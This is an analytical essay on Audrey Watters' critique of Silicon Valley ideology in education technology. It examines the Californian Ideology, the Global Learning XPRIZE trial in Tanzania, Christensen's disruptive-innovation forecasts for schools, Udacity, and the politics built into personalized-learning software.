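# Audrey Watters' critique of Silicon Valley ideology in education technology and AI

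## What does Audrey Watters mean by Silicon Valley ideology?

Audrey Watters is an American writer and historian of education technology, or ed-tech, a term that covers both the technology companies make for or sell to schools, universities and learners and the industry behind it. She argues that this technology is political. In her view, the products and the way they are promoted favour markets over public institutions and the individual over the group, and leave the future of schooling to engineers. "Silicon Valley ideology" is a convenient label for this politics, though Watters has used several names for it and tried to retire one of them.

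Watters came to the subject from the humanities. Her curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in folklore from the University of Oregon and doctoral work there in comparative literature, which she abandoned two chapters into the dissertation, according to the Spencer Fellowship. She wrote the blog Hack Education from 2010 to 2022, and an Oregon State University blog noted in 2016 that she took no advertising or consulting work. Her book *Teaching Machines* (2021) is a history of the devices that psychologists built to automate instruction. Since 2023 she has written a newsletter, Second Breakfast, in which AI has become a main subject. Her training in folklore shows throughout her work, much of which collects the stories that people in the industry tell about the past and the future and asks who gains when others believe them.

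### The Californian ideology

The phrase Watters uses most, "the Californian Ideology," is twenty years older than her best-known use of it. It is the title of an essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster, published in the London magazine *Mute* in September 1995. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) described an outlook that joined the cultural radicalism of the 1960s to free-market economics. Hippies and free-marketeers ought to have disagreed about nearly everything, but Barbrook and Cameron argued that they were united by technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change along a course of its own. If computers were bound to free the individual, both camps could expect the future they wanted without having to win a political argument for it.

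The two camps still pictured that future differently, with one expecting an electronic agora where citizens would speak freely without corporations or governments in the way, and the other an electronic exchange where everyone would be a free trader. Barbrook and Cameron found this mixture in the "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and designers, who lived a little like bohemians and a little like small business owners. They were well paid and controlled their working day, but had only fixed-term contracts.

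The essay persuades mostly by listing what the optimists left out, starting with public money. Computing had depended on the state since the British government paid for work on the first Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in the nineteenth century, and government money paid for California's irrigation, highways, universities and defence industry. The optimists also left out the workers. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that rich white Californians relied on darker-skinned workers to staff their factories, pick their crops and mind their children, while telephone companies passed over poor inner-city districts. They offered Minitel, the French online network, as proof that the technology could develop in other ways. It attracted users because the state telephone company gave the terminals away.

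Barbrook and Cameron's essay was a polemic, and Barbrook has never claimed otherwise. He told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron were too busy setting up a master's course to do any research in the Bay Area for it. Their account of the ideology's origins has held up better than the evidence they first gave for it. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, judge the essay overstated in places and point to later, more patient work. They especially cite Fred Turner's 2006 history of the circle around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which used historical sources to trace the path from the counterculture to the computer business.

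### From "narrative" to "ideology"

Before 2015 Watters usually wrote of a "Silicon Valley narrative", the story that education is broken and the technology industry will fix it. In May 2015, after she spoke at Davidson College, members of the audience told her they did not recognise this narrative. They said the ed-tech enthusiasts they knew wanted to rethink teaching and open up opportunities, and had no interest in expanding markets.

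Her reply on Hack Education first cited the newspaper columns that, in her telling, led the University of Virginia's board to dismiss its president for moving too slowly on MOOCs (massive open online courses, which are free or cheap and have no enrollment limit). It also cited press coverage that hailed Sal Khan, who makes instructional videos, as a messiah of mathematics. But she conceded that her phrase was a poor one. "Silicon Valley" was geographically inaccurate, since many of the startups were in San Francisco, the tax havens in Ireland and the factories in China. She thought "narrative" was inadequate too, and turned to Neil Selwyn, an education researcher who wrote *Distrusting Educational Technology*.

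Selwyn connects educational technology with three ideologies. Libertarianism puts individual liberty first and wants government and collective institutions kept small. Neoliberalism extends markets and competition into services that states used to run. The ideology of the "new economy" welcomes new, technology-driven forms of capitalism and treats them as the condition to which everyone must adapt. Selwyn then makes the argument that mattered to Watters, that dominant ideas become common sense, so people can support them while trying to do something else entirely. A teacher who adopts a reading program because she wants her pupils to read may still be supporting all three ideologies. An ideology therefore doesn't need a teller, as a story does. This gave Watters an answer to the Davidson audience that didn't call anybody insincere, since their colleagues' motives could be exactly as described.

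This argument is powerful, perhaps too powerful. If both good and bad intentions are compatible with the ideology, it is hard to say what could count as evidence against the argument. Watters' narrower questions are stronger because a researcher could answer them. She asks whether praise for "self-directed learning" encourages hostility to institutions, and how much of the Maker Movement, with its workshops and gadgets, is consumer business backed by venture capital.

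Watters kept the term "Californian ideology", quoting the longer 1996 version of Barbrook and Cameron's essay, and expanded the idea. She described California as the end point of American westward conquest and the home of both Hollywood and the computer firms. The state built a great public university system, which Governor Reagan then began to dismantle. By her figures, it also grows two-thirds of the country's produce, and 95% of its farmworkers were born abroad. She wrote that the ideology "ignores race and labor and the water supply" and rests on white supremacy and imperialism. Barbrook and Cameron had already discussed race and labour, and had mentioned irrigation works as an item of public spending. Watters added the emphasis on empire and the application to schools.

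In September 2015 Watters added another element, a focus on the individual, which she called a "cornerstone" of the Californian ideology. She had been reading Richard Beck's book on the child-abuse panic of the 1980s, during which the public focused on accused individuals and ignored structural causes. She tied this focus to self-help, psychology and computing, and said she wanted to think about it more. The idea is a hunch, but a useful one, because readers can look at a piece of software for signs that its designers treat each learner as a separate case.

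The following month she took the argument to a distance-education conference in South Africa. In her slides for *Technology Imperialism, the Californian Ideology, and the Future of Higher Education* (Watters, 2015), she quotes the investor Michael Arrington as saying that success in Silicon Valley depends on merit, whatever a person's age, sex or colour. She called this "total BS". She had promised in May to stop using the phrase "Silicon Valley narrative", but she used it again in her summary of this talk in *Keynotes and Public Talks*, where she describes the talk as an account of the technology industry's plans to "eat the world".

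### A worked case: the Global Learning XPRIZE

One strand of the ideology is techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as engineering problems with a technical fix. The term comes from the critic Evgeny Morozov, who in 2013 described a Silicon Valley tendency to recast complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Hepp and colleagues treat techno-solutionism as one part of the Californian ideology, which also includes ideas about how society should be run.

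Watters found what she called a perfect example in September 2014, when XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs innovation contests, announced a $15 million competition for open-source software that children in developing countries could use to teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic. Five finalists would get $1 million each for a field test, and the best of them would get another $10 million. THE Journal's *Next XPrize Aims for Worldwide Student Literacy* (2014) quoted the chairman, Peter Diamandis, saying the world would never build enough schools or train enough teachers. Matt Keller, who directed the prize, told Alabama Public Radio (2014) that getting every child into school would take 3 million more teachers and 1.1 million more schools. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *X Prize Taps the Crowd to Tackle Global Education*, he acknowledged that the competition's premise, that children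 can teach themselves to read, was "still unproven".

On Hack Education, Watters objected to the $500 application fee, which she compared with an average annual income of $315 in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa. She also objected that children would have to learn English and, above all, that the solution would come from software and distant engineers rather than from the communities concerned. She called this "infrastructural imperialism", a phrase she borrowed from the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, because whatever the lessons contained, they would arrive on an Android tablet, along with Google's data-mining and the telecommunications companies' terms. She suspected that the sponsors were also thinking of teachers in rich countries, who are expensive and bargain collectively.

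Before the contest ended in May 2019, the organisers ran the trial in Swahili in the Tanga region of Tanzania. *Expert perspectives on how educational technology may support autonomous learning* (Huntington, Goulding and Pitchford, 2023) describes the design. About 2,500 children aged 9 to 11 in 172 villages took part. Each finalist's software went to 30 villages, and 22 control villages got no tablets. The children used tablets charged at solar stations for 15 months, and independent assessors tested them before and after.

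*US, UK teams share $10M XPRIZE award for child literacy* (Rogers, 2019) reports that 2% of the children could read a sentence in Swahili at the start and 30% had basic reading skills at the end. XPRIZE (2019) reported that over 90% could not read a single word beforehand and that the trial cut this figure in half. The judges could not separate the top two teams, Kitkit School (Berkeley and Seoul) and onebillion (London and Nairobi), so they split the grand prize. These figures compare children at two dates without subtracting what children in the control villages learned in the same months. About 70% of the children still lacked basic reading skills after 15 months. Even so, three-quarters of the children had never been to school, and for them this was a real gain that Watters' 2014 post gave readers no reason to expect.

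Her objection about English lapsed when the trial moved to Swahili, but it had been a reasonable complaint about the published rules, and another critic, Harry Keller (2014), had made it too. Her objection to the fee was weaker. Opportunities for Africans, which circulated the rules, specified that only teams formally entering the contest would pay, so the comparison with average income is relevant to who could compete but not to what a child's lessons would cost. Her prediction about distant engineers was largely right, since no finalist listed a base in Tanzania. Her concern about infrastructure was only partly borne out. The tablets were Google's, but the rules in XPRIZE's *Empowering children to take control of their own learning* obliged finalists to release code and content under licences that let anyone copy, translate and adapt them, which fits poorly with an attempt to capture a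 market.

Her central complaint, that software is put in place of people, has held up best. Every village had a "Mama" or "Baba" whom the organisers paid to keep the tablets and the solar station working and told not to help with the learning. Huntington and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had worked on the competition and heard of so much community support that they doubted how far the children had learned alone. Eleven of the 14 lived in the United States and one in Tanzania, so this is not the villagers' own account. In a second study, *Education for out-of-school children* (2023), Huntington, Pitchford and Goulding found that earlier schooling, literate relatives and a caregiver without a job all predicted better results among 2,041 of the children. In *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries*, one finalist team (McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, 2020) listed the things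 that developers in rich countries take for granted, such as reliable electricity and technical support, and recorded how each assumption failed.

The later use of onebillion's software in Malawi's schools is more telling than the trial. International Education News' *Bringing a Tablet-Based Foundational Learning Program to All the Primary Schools* (2025) describes a government partnership in which pupils spend 150 minutes a week on tablets to supplement ordinary teaching. The rollout is uneven. In one district, the Malawian newspaper The Nation found the software in 92 of 394 primary schools, with damaged tablets among the difficulties. Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2026), in *Last Mile Education Technology*, cite nine small trials with good results and have begun a large randomised one, due to finish in 2028. The technology's largest use has been in schools, although its backers promoted it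 as a way round them. That supports Watters on the limits of software alone, but it counts against her darker suggestion, in the same 2014 post, that ed-tech might be unable to serve liberating ends at all.

### Does she think schools are fine as they are?

More than 80% of pupils in Malawi finish the fourth grade unable to read a single familiar word, even though they have schools and teachers. Anyone who criticizes the prize's technological solution can therefore seem to be defending the status quo.

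In 2016 Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist who writes about the future of universities, said that Watters had "more or less savaged" the idea that higher education could do a better job. Watters called that inference absurd. She replied that it assumes there are only two sides, so that anyone who rejects the industry's future must oppose the future altogether, and that change can come only through technology. She made a similar argument about the word "Luddite". In her retelling, the English textile workers objected to working on looms owned by the factory, which took away control of their labour, rather than to mechanised looms themselves.

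Watters' earlier writing bears her out and shows that she does not think schools are fine. In the XPRIZE post she had described formal education itself as an instrument of empire, and in May 2015 she remarked that people fail to examine the ideology of education as well. But her reply to Keller does not offer an alternative. Keller had argued from a shortage of millions of teachers, and Watters responded with questions about who would own the solution. They are good questions, but a ministry of education with 80% of its fourth-graders unable to read would also want to know what she would do instead.

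### What the word "ideology" adds

A sceptic might say that Watters is merely describing companies trying to sell things, and that if commercial interest explains their behaviour, ideology adds nothing to the explanation.

The later scholarship gives some reason to resist that. Hepp and colleagues argue that the Californian ideology grew up among hackers, hobbyists and online communities, many with little to sell, rather than as cover for corporations defending their market position. It persists in groups that dislike the big firms but still expect digital tools to deliver a better society. In the interview with Schneider, Barbrook says he thinks the ideology addresses technical workers, not the general public, and serves to "mobilize them behind big capital". Although profit explains why owners want programmers to work long hours, it does not explain why the programmers believe those hours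 are changing the world.

The XPRIZE is a fair test of the difference. Its organisers said that, unlike their other contests, this one lacked a clear market incentive, and they made the finalists give their work away. There were still commercial hopes. In Devex's *Global Learning XPRIZE finalists chase $10M prize for literacy solutions*, Keller spoke of a market of a billion people "at the bottom rung". But hope of future sales does not explain why donors, engineers and United Nations agencies backed a test of children learning without a teacher, since tablets that assist a teacher would have sold just as well. A shared belief that individuals can teach themselves with only a machine does explain it. The belief also seems to have been fairly easy to give up, which suggests that its hold was weaker than Watters' talk of empire implies. Once the software reached Malawi, the people running the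 programme put it in classrooms and began training staff.

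## Why does Watters call disruptive innovation a myth, and how have its forecasts fared?

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, would have called the unschooled children in the Tanzanian trial "non-consumers", people whose only alternative to a new product is nothing. He thought new technologies should reach non-consumers first. His theory of disruptive innovation, set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), became one of the technology industry's favourite explanations of how change happens, but Watters treats it as closer to a religion.

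### How disruption is supposed to work

Christensen wanted to explain why well-run companies lose to weaker rivals. An established company earns most from its demanding customers, so it keeps improving its product for them. Christensen called these improvements sustaining innovations. Eventually the product is better than many people need and costs more than they want to pay, so a newcomer can enter with something cheap and inferior. The newcomer sells to non-consumers, who weren't buying this kind of product at all, or to low-end customers the established company hardly wants. Its product then improves until mainstream customers switch to it.

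In *The Christensen Institute's Calbright Position is Dangerously Dogmatic* (2020), Michael Feldstein, an ed-tech analyst who admires Christensen's books, gives Google Docs as an example of disruptive innovation. He tried it several times in its early years and went back to Microsoft Word. Google kept improving it, and it now handles a large share of what people do with a word processor. An innovation can be disruptive in this sense without being brilliant, and some brilliant innovations, such as the iPhone, are not disruptive.

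In *Disrupting Class* (2008), Christensen, Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson applied the theory to American schools. As Reilly (2017) recounts in *Is K-12 public education being disrupted*, they argued that schools had spent $60 billion on computers with little effect on teaching because of "cramming", or fitting new technology into existing practice. They wanted schools to use new technology first where pupils had no alternative. Because the law requires children to attend school, few are complete "non-consumers" of education, but many cannot take particular courses. A rural school, for example, may have nobody to teach college-level calculus. They expected online courses to fill these gaps first, improve, and then spread to the rest of the timetable.

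They also predicted that about half of high-school courses would be online by 2019. The Christensen Institute (2008), then called the Innosight Institute, put the share in 2007 at about 1%, and the version of its press release in Government Technology adds a forecast of 10% in about six years. These figures come from a substitution curve, which tracks the ratio of new to old on the assumption that it grows by a constant factor each year. To go from 1:99 in 2007 to 1:1 in 2019, the ratio must grow by about 47% a year, and the same rate gives a share of 10% in about 2013. The share itself follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

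### A sacred story

In *The Myth of Disruptive Innovation*, published on Hack Education in May 2013, Watters used "myth" as folklorists do, to mean a culture's sacred story, which explains where things came from and where they are going, and which believers hold to be true. She said she was not calling Christensen's account of markets false. She objected that people in the technology industry accepted it without question and applied it to almost anything, including photo-sharing apps and electric cars, many of which were sustaining innovations by Christensen's own definition.

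Watters thought the industry had adopted the theory's most apocalyptic part. People in the industry announced the death of newspapers, Hollywood, books and the Web, attributing each to a new technology. Watters recognised the plot from the work of Daniel Wojcik, a folklorist who studied American beliefs about the apocalypse and had supervised her master's thesis. She summarised it as "Doom. Suffering. Change. Then paradise." She added that the people who tell this story usually count themselves among the chosen.

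The essay was a response to a new Christensen Institute paper about "hybrid innovations", which combine a new technology with the old one and serve existing customers. The paper's main example was blended learning, in which pupils learn partly online and partly from a teacher in the room. The paper now predicted that technology in elementary schools would improve the ordinary classroom rather than replace it. It still predicted disruption in high schools, but Reilly notes that it now said the wait might be "quite long". Watters compared this change to the way prophets adjust a forecast when the appointed day passes.

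Getting Smart's *The Metaphor of Disruptive Innovation* was a direct and friendly reply to Watters. Its author, who had led software teams, accepted much of her criticism and said that Silicon Valley often sounds tone-deaf about education. But the author preferred to call disruption a metaphor that helps people see how businesses change but fails when stretched too far. On that reading, the hybrid paper was an ordinary revision where the metaphor no longer fit. This is a fair defence of the paper, since researchers are supposed to revise a theory that fits badly, but it is less help to *Disrupting Class*, which had forecast a specific percentage and year.

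### The lobbying charge

Watters also accused the institute of lobbying for the future it forecast. As evidence, she wrote that it belonged to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which she described as a corporate lobbying organisation that drafts laws to help for-profit online schools. An institute spokesperson told her, "We have never been a member of ALEC," and asked for a correction.

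Watters left the sentence in place and added a note on 15 June 2013 reporting the denial. She explained that she couldn't check with ALEC because it doesn't publish its membership. The website ALEC Exposed listed the institute as a member, and another watchdog, LittleSis, described it as a reform group that ALEC endorsed. The LittleSis description doesn't show that the institute was a member, and a list from a critic of ALEC is weak evidence against a flat denial. Watters should have changed the sentence to say that the claim was in dispute.

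Watters didn't need ALEC to make her case. In *Avoid the hype* (2013), published within weeks of her essay, Horn urged governments to pay online providers for results, stop regulating inputs such as class time, and let pupils advance when they had mastered a subject. He warned that the "window" for these policies might close. Forecasting a change while campaigning to shape it is not improper, and Horn was candid that the theory could not show whether the result would be good for pupils. But a forecast that depends on legislators changing the rules is a weaker claim than one about what technology will do by itself.

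### Half of all high-school courses

A story can be shaped like a myth and still be true. Watters' own list of end-times stories includes nuclear war, which is a real danger. Reading disruption as folklore can explain why people find it attractive, but Watters needs the record of what happened in schools to show that Christensen's followers were wrong about them.

Nobody measured the share of courses directly, but a rough estimate is possible. Horn conceded in *Hype, Hope and Humblepie for Predictions About Digital Learning* (2019) that researchers had stopped collecting the data behind the forecast in 2007. Education Week (2017) cites a consultancy's estimate that pupils took 4.5 million supplemental online courses in 2014–15. The country has about 15 million public high-school pupils, who take at least six courses each, for a total of about 90 million. Even if all those online courses had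 been high-school courses, their share would have been about 5%, compared with more than 10% on the forecast curve.

Full-time online schools add little to the total. The Digital Learning Collaborative's *Snapshot 2019* (2019) counted about 310,000 pupils in them across all grades, growing by about 6% a year. Even if all of these pupils were in high school, the total would rise to around 7%. The 2019 figure was therefore probably below 10%, unless one counts ordinary classes that use some online material.

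State and federal figures are consistent with this. Michigan is one of a few states that require pupils to take an online course before graduating. Michigan Virtual's *Michigan's K-12 Virtual Learning Effectiveness Report 2018-19* shows that 8% of the state's pupils took a virtual course that year, and 85% of those were in high school. That is a little over a fifth of high-school pupils, most of whom took their other courses in person. NCES's *Online courses*, a table from the federal education statistics agency, shows that close to half of public high schools offered at least one fully online course before the pandemic. In nearly half of those schools, at most a tenth of the pupils enrolled.

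The three authors had also promised that the courses would be much better and cost a third as much. Michigan pupils who took virtual courses passed 55% of them, compared with 76% of their other courses. Some of the gap must arise because schools use online courses for pupils who have already failed a subject. But pupils in poverty passed only 48% of their virtual courses, so the courses were helping pupils whom schools already served badly the least.

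### Wrong number, right theory?

The book's defenders have given answers that do not fit together well. In 2013 Horn said the forecast had always meant courses online "in some form or fashion", at least 90% of them blended. The same year, an editor wrote in Education Next's *While K–12 Schools Resist, Digital Learning Disrupts Higher Education* that the estimate had been optimistic when written and now looked "out of reach". In a 2016 guest post for Education Elements, *Beyond Disrupting Class*, Horn still expected to miss by only "a couple years". By 2020 Thomas Arnett of the Christensen Institute was calling the forecast "on target". His *Has online learning really disrupted K-12 education in the U.S* (2020) relied on a survey in which 65% of teachers said they used digital learning tools every day. That figure does not measure how many courses are online, since it would include a teacher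 who sets a ten-minute maths game each morning.

Counting blended classes toward the forecast creates a worse problem. Reilly points out that most blended learning keeps the ordinary classroom and adds software to it, a practice *Disrupting Class* condemned as cramming. Arnett agrees that schools crammed online learning onto their existing teaching. The defenders can't count these classes as a success for the forecast and also blame them for the lack of improvement in results.

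Horn had some evidence for the hybrid theory. In Education Next's *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow*, he cited a 2013 survey of California school districts and charter schools. Among elementary respondents using online learning, 80% rotated pupils between computers and a teacher. In high-school districts, the most common model was "à la carte", in which a pupil takes a whole course online alongside ordinary classes. This pattern fits the hybrid paper, but the survey counted any district with some online learning, even if only one class used it. Horn acknowledged that he could not tell from the survey whether the 50% forecast was on track.

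John Watson, who had tracked online schooling for years, offered a different defence. *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right* (Watson, 2019) argued that Christensen had correctly predicted that school districts would be slow to innovate. Christensen did predict this in 2008, but anyone who had watched schools for a while could have done so without a theory of disruption. The theory's distinctive claim is that newcomers overtake the slow incumbents, and Watson agrees that this did not happen.

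Arnett also argues, in Education Next's *Is Disruptive Innovation Driving K-12 Privatization*, that the book never claimed public schools would be disrupted, only the textbook publishers and others who sell to them. He gives good reasons why schools are hard to displace: every child already has a place, and working parents need somewhere safe for their children to spend the day. Those reasons applied equally in 2008, when Christensen, Horn and Johnson forecast that half of high-school courses would go online. Feldstein lost patience with this kind of defence, complaining that advocates had lowered their forecast of college bankruptcies from half to perhaps a quarter, and had moved from MOOCs to other disruptive technologies, without saying what evidence would prove them wrong.

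Horn deserves credit for eventually admitting some of this. In 2019 he wrote that the hopes for teaching tailored to each pupil had "fallen short", and he told Klein (2020) in *Clayton Christensen* that he and his co-authors had been "overly optimistic". Watters' comparison with prophets fits the years of revised forecasts better than it fits these admissions.

### Ten universities

In 2012, Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the MOOC company Udacity, told *Wired* that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them.

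Free teaching materials had been online for years without attracting much press. MOOCs were also free and online, but they gave journalists a much better story. Thrun said education was so broken that it needed "a little bit of Silicon Valley magic", and journalists could present him as an outsider who would fix it, although he and the founders of the rival company Coursera had all worked at Stanford. Educators such as Stephen Downes and George Siemens, who had run open courses before the boom, fitted the story less well and got less attention. Watters' reading of disruption as a myth is most useful here, because it helps explain why some free courses made headlines and others did not.

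San José State University tested Udacity in spring 2013 with three for-credit courses in remedial mathematics, college algebra and statistics. In each course, at most 51% of the Udacity students passed, compared with at least 74% in the campus versions, and the university suspended the partnership that July. The two groups differed, however, because the online students included high-school pupils and people who had already failed the remedial course. Pass rates in the summer session were much higher in most subjects, but many of those students already had degrees. The trial was therefore a poor measure of online teaching in general, but a better test of the promise that MOOCs would serve students whom universities had failed, and the results for that promise were bad.

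Thrun told *Fast Company* later in 2013 that Udacity had "a lousy product", and the company turned to job training. The consulting firm Accenture announced in March 2024 that it would buy Udacity. Watters wrongly dates the sale to 2018 in a May 2026 essay. Thrun's forecast runs to 2062, so it has not failed yet, but nothing since 2012 suggests that only ten universities will remain by then.

### Did the theory work in business?

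Reilly takes roughly the view that disruptive innovation may be a sound business theory wrongly applied to schools and universities, arguing that school districts answer to voters and legislatures, not shareholders. The historian Jill Lepore went further in *The New Yorker* in June 2014 and attacked the theory's application to business itself. *Christensen's Disruptive Innovation after the Lepore Critique* (2014) summarises her case. In the disk-drive industry, one of Christensen's central examples, Lepore found that the long-term winners were companies good at incremental improvement, whether or not they had been first with the disruptive product. Christensen disputed some of her examples and called her article a "criminal act of dishonesty".

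Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in 2015. They asked industry experts about 77 of the cases that Christensen and his co-authors had cited, to see whether four parts of the theory applied: that the established companies were improving their products, that the improvements had exceeded what customers needed, that the companies could have responded, and that the newcomer brought them down. All four applied in only seven cases. A pattern that holds in full for one in eleven of its own examples seems too weak to justify a forecast with a specific date for the nation's high schools, although the standard is demanding and managers may still learn from a case that meets three of the four conditions.

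The 2014 post on Lepore's critique also suggests that the theory survived such criticism because it is a theory of who should be in charge. If skilled employees always want to improve the product, and better products sink established companies, then managers must overrule those employees. This is an interpretation, and the post offers little direct evidence of what managers were thinking. But it fits the MOOC boom, when the companies' founders took their case to investors, politicians and university presidents and largely bypassed the professors. California's governor, for example, attended the signing of San José State's contract with Udacity.

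## How does Watters think libertarian ideas get into classroom software?

In December 2012, shortly before San José State began its trial of Udacity, Thrun invited about ten people, including Watters, to Palo Alto to discuss the future of teaching. He had promised them a zeppelin ride over San Francisco, but the zeppelin company had gone out of business, so he took them out in one of Google's self-driving cars, a project he had worked on. Watters built a talk around that ride, "Driverless Ed-Tech", which she gave at the University of Edinburgh in March 2017 and published on Hack Education. In it, she moves step by step from a car on a freeway to the claim that American classroom software carries libertarian politics.

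### The car and the map

On the freeway, Thrun took his hands off the wheel and explained to his passengers that the car collected huge amounts of data to map the road and move along it efficiently. Watters came away thinking that many engineers picture learning in the same way. In this picture, a company with enough data about how students move through a course can map it, find where most of them get stuck, and send everyone along the quickest route.

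Watters asked her audience to treat this as a computer scientist's metaphor. Finding the quickest route on a map requires a destination that has already been chosen. The map also leaves out whatever its makers did not think to include. When a passenger asked what would happen if a tree fell in front of the car, Thrun said that the car would stop and the human driver would take over. Watters added that Uber's test cars in San Francisco had been turning across bicycle lanes because their software had no model of a bicycle lane. She thinks unexpected things happen all the time in classrooms too.

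The map describes adaptive software fairly well, but Watters based it on a car ride, not on Udacity's products. She conceded that the MOOC companies had little artificial intelligence in their courses. They were collecting data that they might one day use to draw a map.

### "Uber for education"

After the ride, a hired driver took the guests back to their hotel, and a professor boasted to him about the self-driving car. "So, you just put me out of a job?" the driver asked. Watters thinks the usual warning that robots are coming for people's jobs hides the fact that business owners choose to automate work instead of paying people to do it. She thinks this is as true of teaching as of driving.

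Her main evidence is Thrun's own comparison of Udacity's platform to Uber. By 2015 Udacity was paying about 300 freelancers to review students' programming projects, and Thrun told Byrnes (2015), in *Uber for Education*, that the company had built "an Uber-like platform" on which anybody with a computer could become a reviewer. Students rated the reviewers, who needed good ratings to keep getting work. Thrun said the best-paid reviewer made more than $17,000 a month, while a typical part-time college teacher made about $2,000. He compared Udacity's top earner with an ordinary teacher and left out what an ordinary reviewer earned. Watters also quotes a *Financial Times* report that Thrun did not want tenured professors, because tenure limits a company's ability to react to the market.

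Watters reads "Uber for education" as a plan for teachers' working conditions. Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors, campaigned against a drivers' union in Seattle and intended to replace the drivers with automated cars. Tenure, unions, and the rules about who may teach and which institutions may award degrees stand in the way of such a plan in education, and Watters pointed out that the largest union in the United States is a teachers' union. The comparison with Uber also appealed to people outside Silicon Valley. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had called for an "Uber-ized" education, and in the week of the talk the education secretary, Betsy DeVos, compared opponents of school choice to taxi companies fighting ride-sharing.

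The full interview with Thrun complicates Watters' account. He told Byrnes that Udacity used human reviewers because a "dedicated human touch" led to much deeper learning and computers were "not smart enough yet." Udacity had therefore added people to its courses, which doesn't fit the idea of a driverless university. The word "yet" does fit Watters' expectation that companies would rely on cheap freelancers only until software could replace them. But she also acknowledged that universities had already made teaching insecure without help from startups. By her figure, more than three-quarters of American college teachers were already adjuncts, on short contracts and often without benefits.

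In February 2017, a month before the Edinburgh talk, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed nearly 700 founders of technology companies, most of them millionaires, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In Good Authority's *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017), two of the researchers call the founders "decidedly not libertarians." Of those surveyed, 82% supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 82% wanted to raise taxes on incomes above $1 million. Yet 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the general public, and 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers.

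So Watters was wrong about the founders' politics as a whole but right about the part that matters most to teachers. The survey covered the whole technology industry, though, and ed-tech founders may differ. Commercial interest may not fully explain the founders' opinions, because Broockman and colleagues found many of the same opinions among Stanford undergraduates studying computer science, who had no employees, but not among those studying biology.

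### The private car as a model for the classroom

Watters then compared personalized learning to the private car. Personalized learning is instruction, usually by software, that adjusts its pace or content to each student. A car's owner chooses when to leave and where to go, while a bus follows a route that a community has set for everyone and stops for other people. Advertisements call the car owner's choice freedom, although factories make thousands of identical cars. Companies sell personalized software by promising the same freedom, with each student moving at her own pace and in her own direction. Watters thinks this promise encourages people to see education as a private investment and to stop paying for the shared version, as some American towns had stopped developing public transport and relied on Uber.

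Watters said libertarians use these technologies against governments and unions. Her strongest claim was that the design and the code themselves also carry libertarian tenets, which she listed as "order, freedom, work, self-governance, and individualism". For her, the important one was individualism, which she had called a cornerstone of the Californian ideology two years earlier.

Her example was the Math Emporium at Virginia Tech, where 8,000 students a year took introductory mathematics at computers in a former discount store. Four instructors, none of them professors, led seven courses. According to the *Washington Post* article she quoted, pass rates had gone up. Watters dismissed this as "good traffic data" and said, without giving a source, that students hated the place.

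The Emporium is a poor example of libertarian design, because its students clicked through a fixed series of modules, which is hardly self-governance. Watters saw this problem and answered that the freedom is only advertised. In her view, a driverless university is still driven by the engineers who write its algorithms, and students and faculty can't see them at work. She describes control by experts well, but "libertarian" is a strange name for it.

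In *Silicon startup schools* (2016), Ben Williamson, an education researcher then at the University of Stirling, studied four school projects with technology money or founders behind them. He called their outlook technocratic, meaning that it put technical expertise above political argument. One of the four was AltSchool, a chain of small private schools that Max Ventilla, a former Google executive, founded in 2013. AltSchool described its software as a "central operating system for education". The software gathered each pupil's work and test results into a profile that showed the teacher which skills the child had mastered.

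AltSchool is also the best evidence that design habits can pass from the technology industry into a school. Williamson reports in *Educating Silicon Valley* that Ventilla had been head of personalization at Google and had helped build a service that tracked people's activity to tailor what it showed them. Ventilla's chief technology officer had run engineering for Google's home page. But Williamson worked from the projects' websites and press coverage, and did not examine any code or watch any lessons. He inferred from a recommended reading list and some marketing copy that AltSchool's platform could mine pupils' data for signs of character and resilience. His second article also quotes Watters, so it is not entirely independent support for her.

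### Through the investors

Watters also describes a route through investors, which does not depend on what programmers believe. In a closing note to *Venture-Backed Conspiracies* in January 2025, she listed the investors who had shaped ed-tech. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, popularised the idea of a "higher education bubble" (that college costs far more than it is worth) and paid young people to drop out. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape, funded many ed-tech startups, including AltSchool. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook promoted personalized learning through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which he set up with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

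In *The Prime Directive*, published in Second Breakfast in July 2025, Watters argued that Thiel's claim of a higher education bubble had given business interests an excuse to take over education at every level. By that reasoning, if college is a bad investment, the people who run it have no special claim to stay in charge.

Williamson's details mostly support Watters' account. The Thiel Fellowship gave $100,000 each to people aged 22 or under to work on their own projects outside university. AltSchool raised $33 million from investors and then another $100 million in 2015, and its backers included Thiel, Zuckerberg and Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's Steve Jobs. Zuckerberg and Chan promised 99% of their Facebook stock, then worth about $45 billion, to a range of causes that included personalized learning. They chose to do this through a limited liability company, which can give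 money away, invest for profit and lobby politicians. By 2017, 20,000 students in 27 states were using a learning platform from their partner Summit Public Schools.

Investors can shape software without anyone writing a political belief into it. An investor who wants a large return needs a product that can spread to thousands of schools without a matching increase in staff. Software that a child can use alone suits this better than a method that depends on a skilled teacher and a particular group of pupils. The investors need not agree about politics. Thiel was advising Donald Trump by the end of 2016, while Powell Jobs was a prominent Democratic donor, and both had put money into the same school company.

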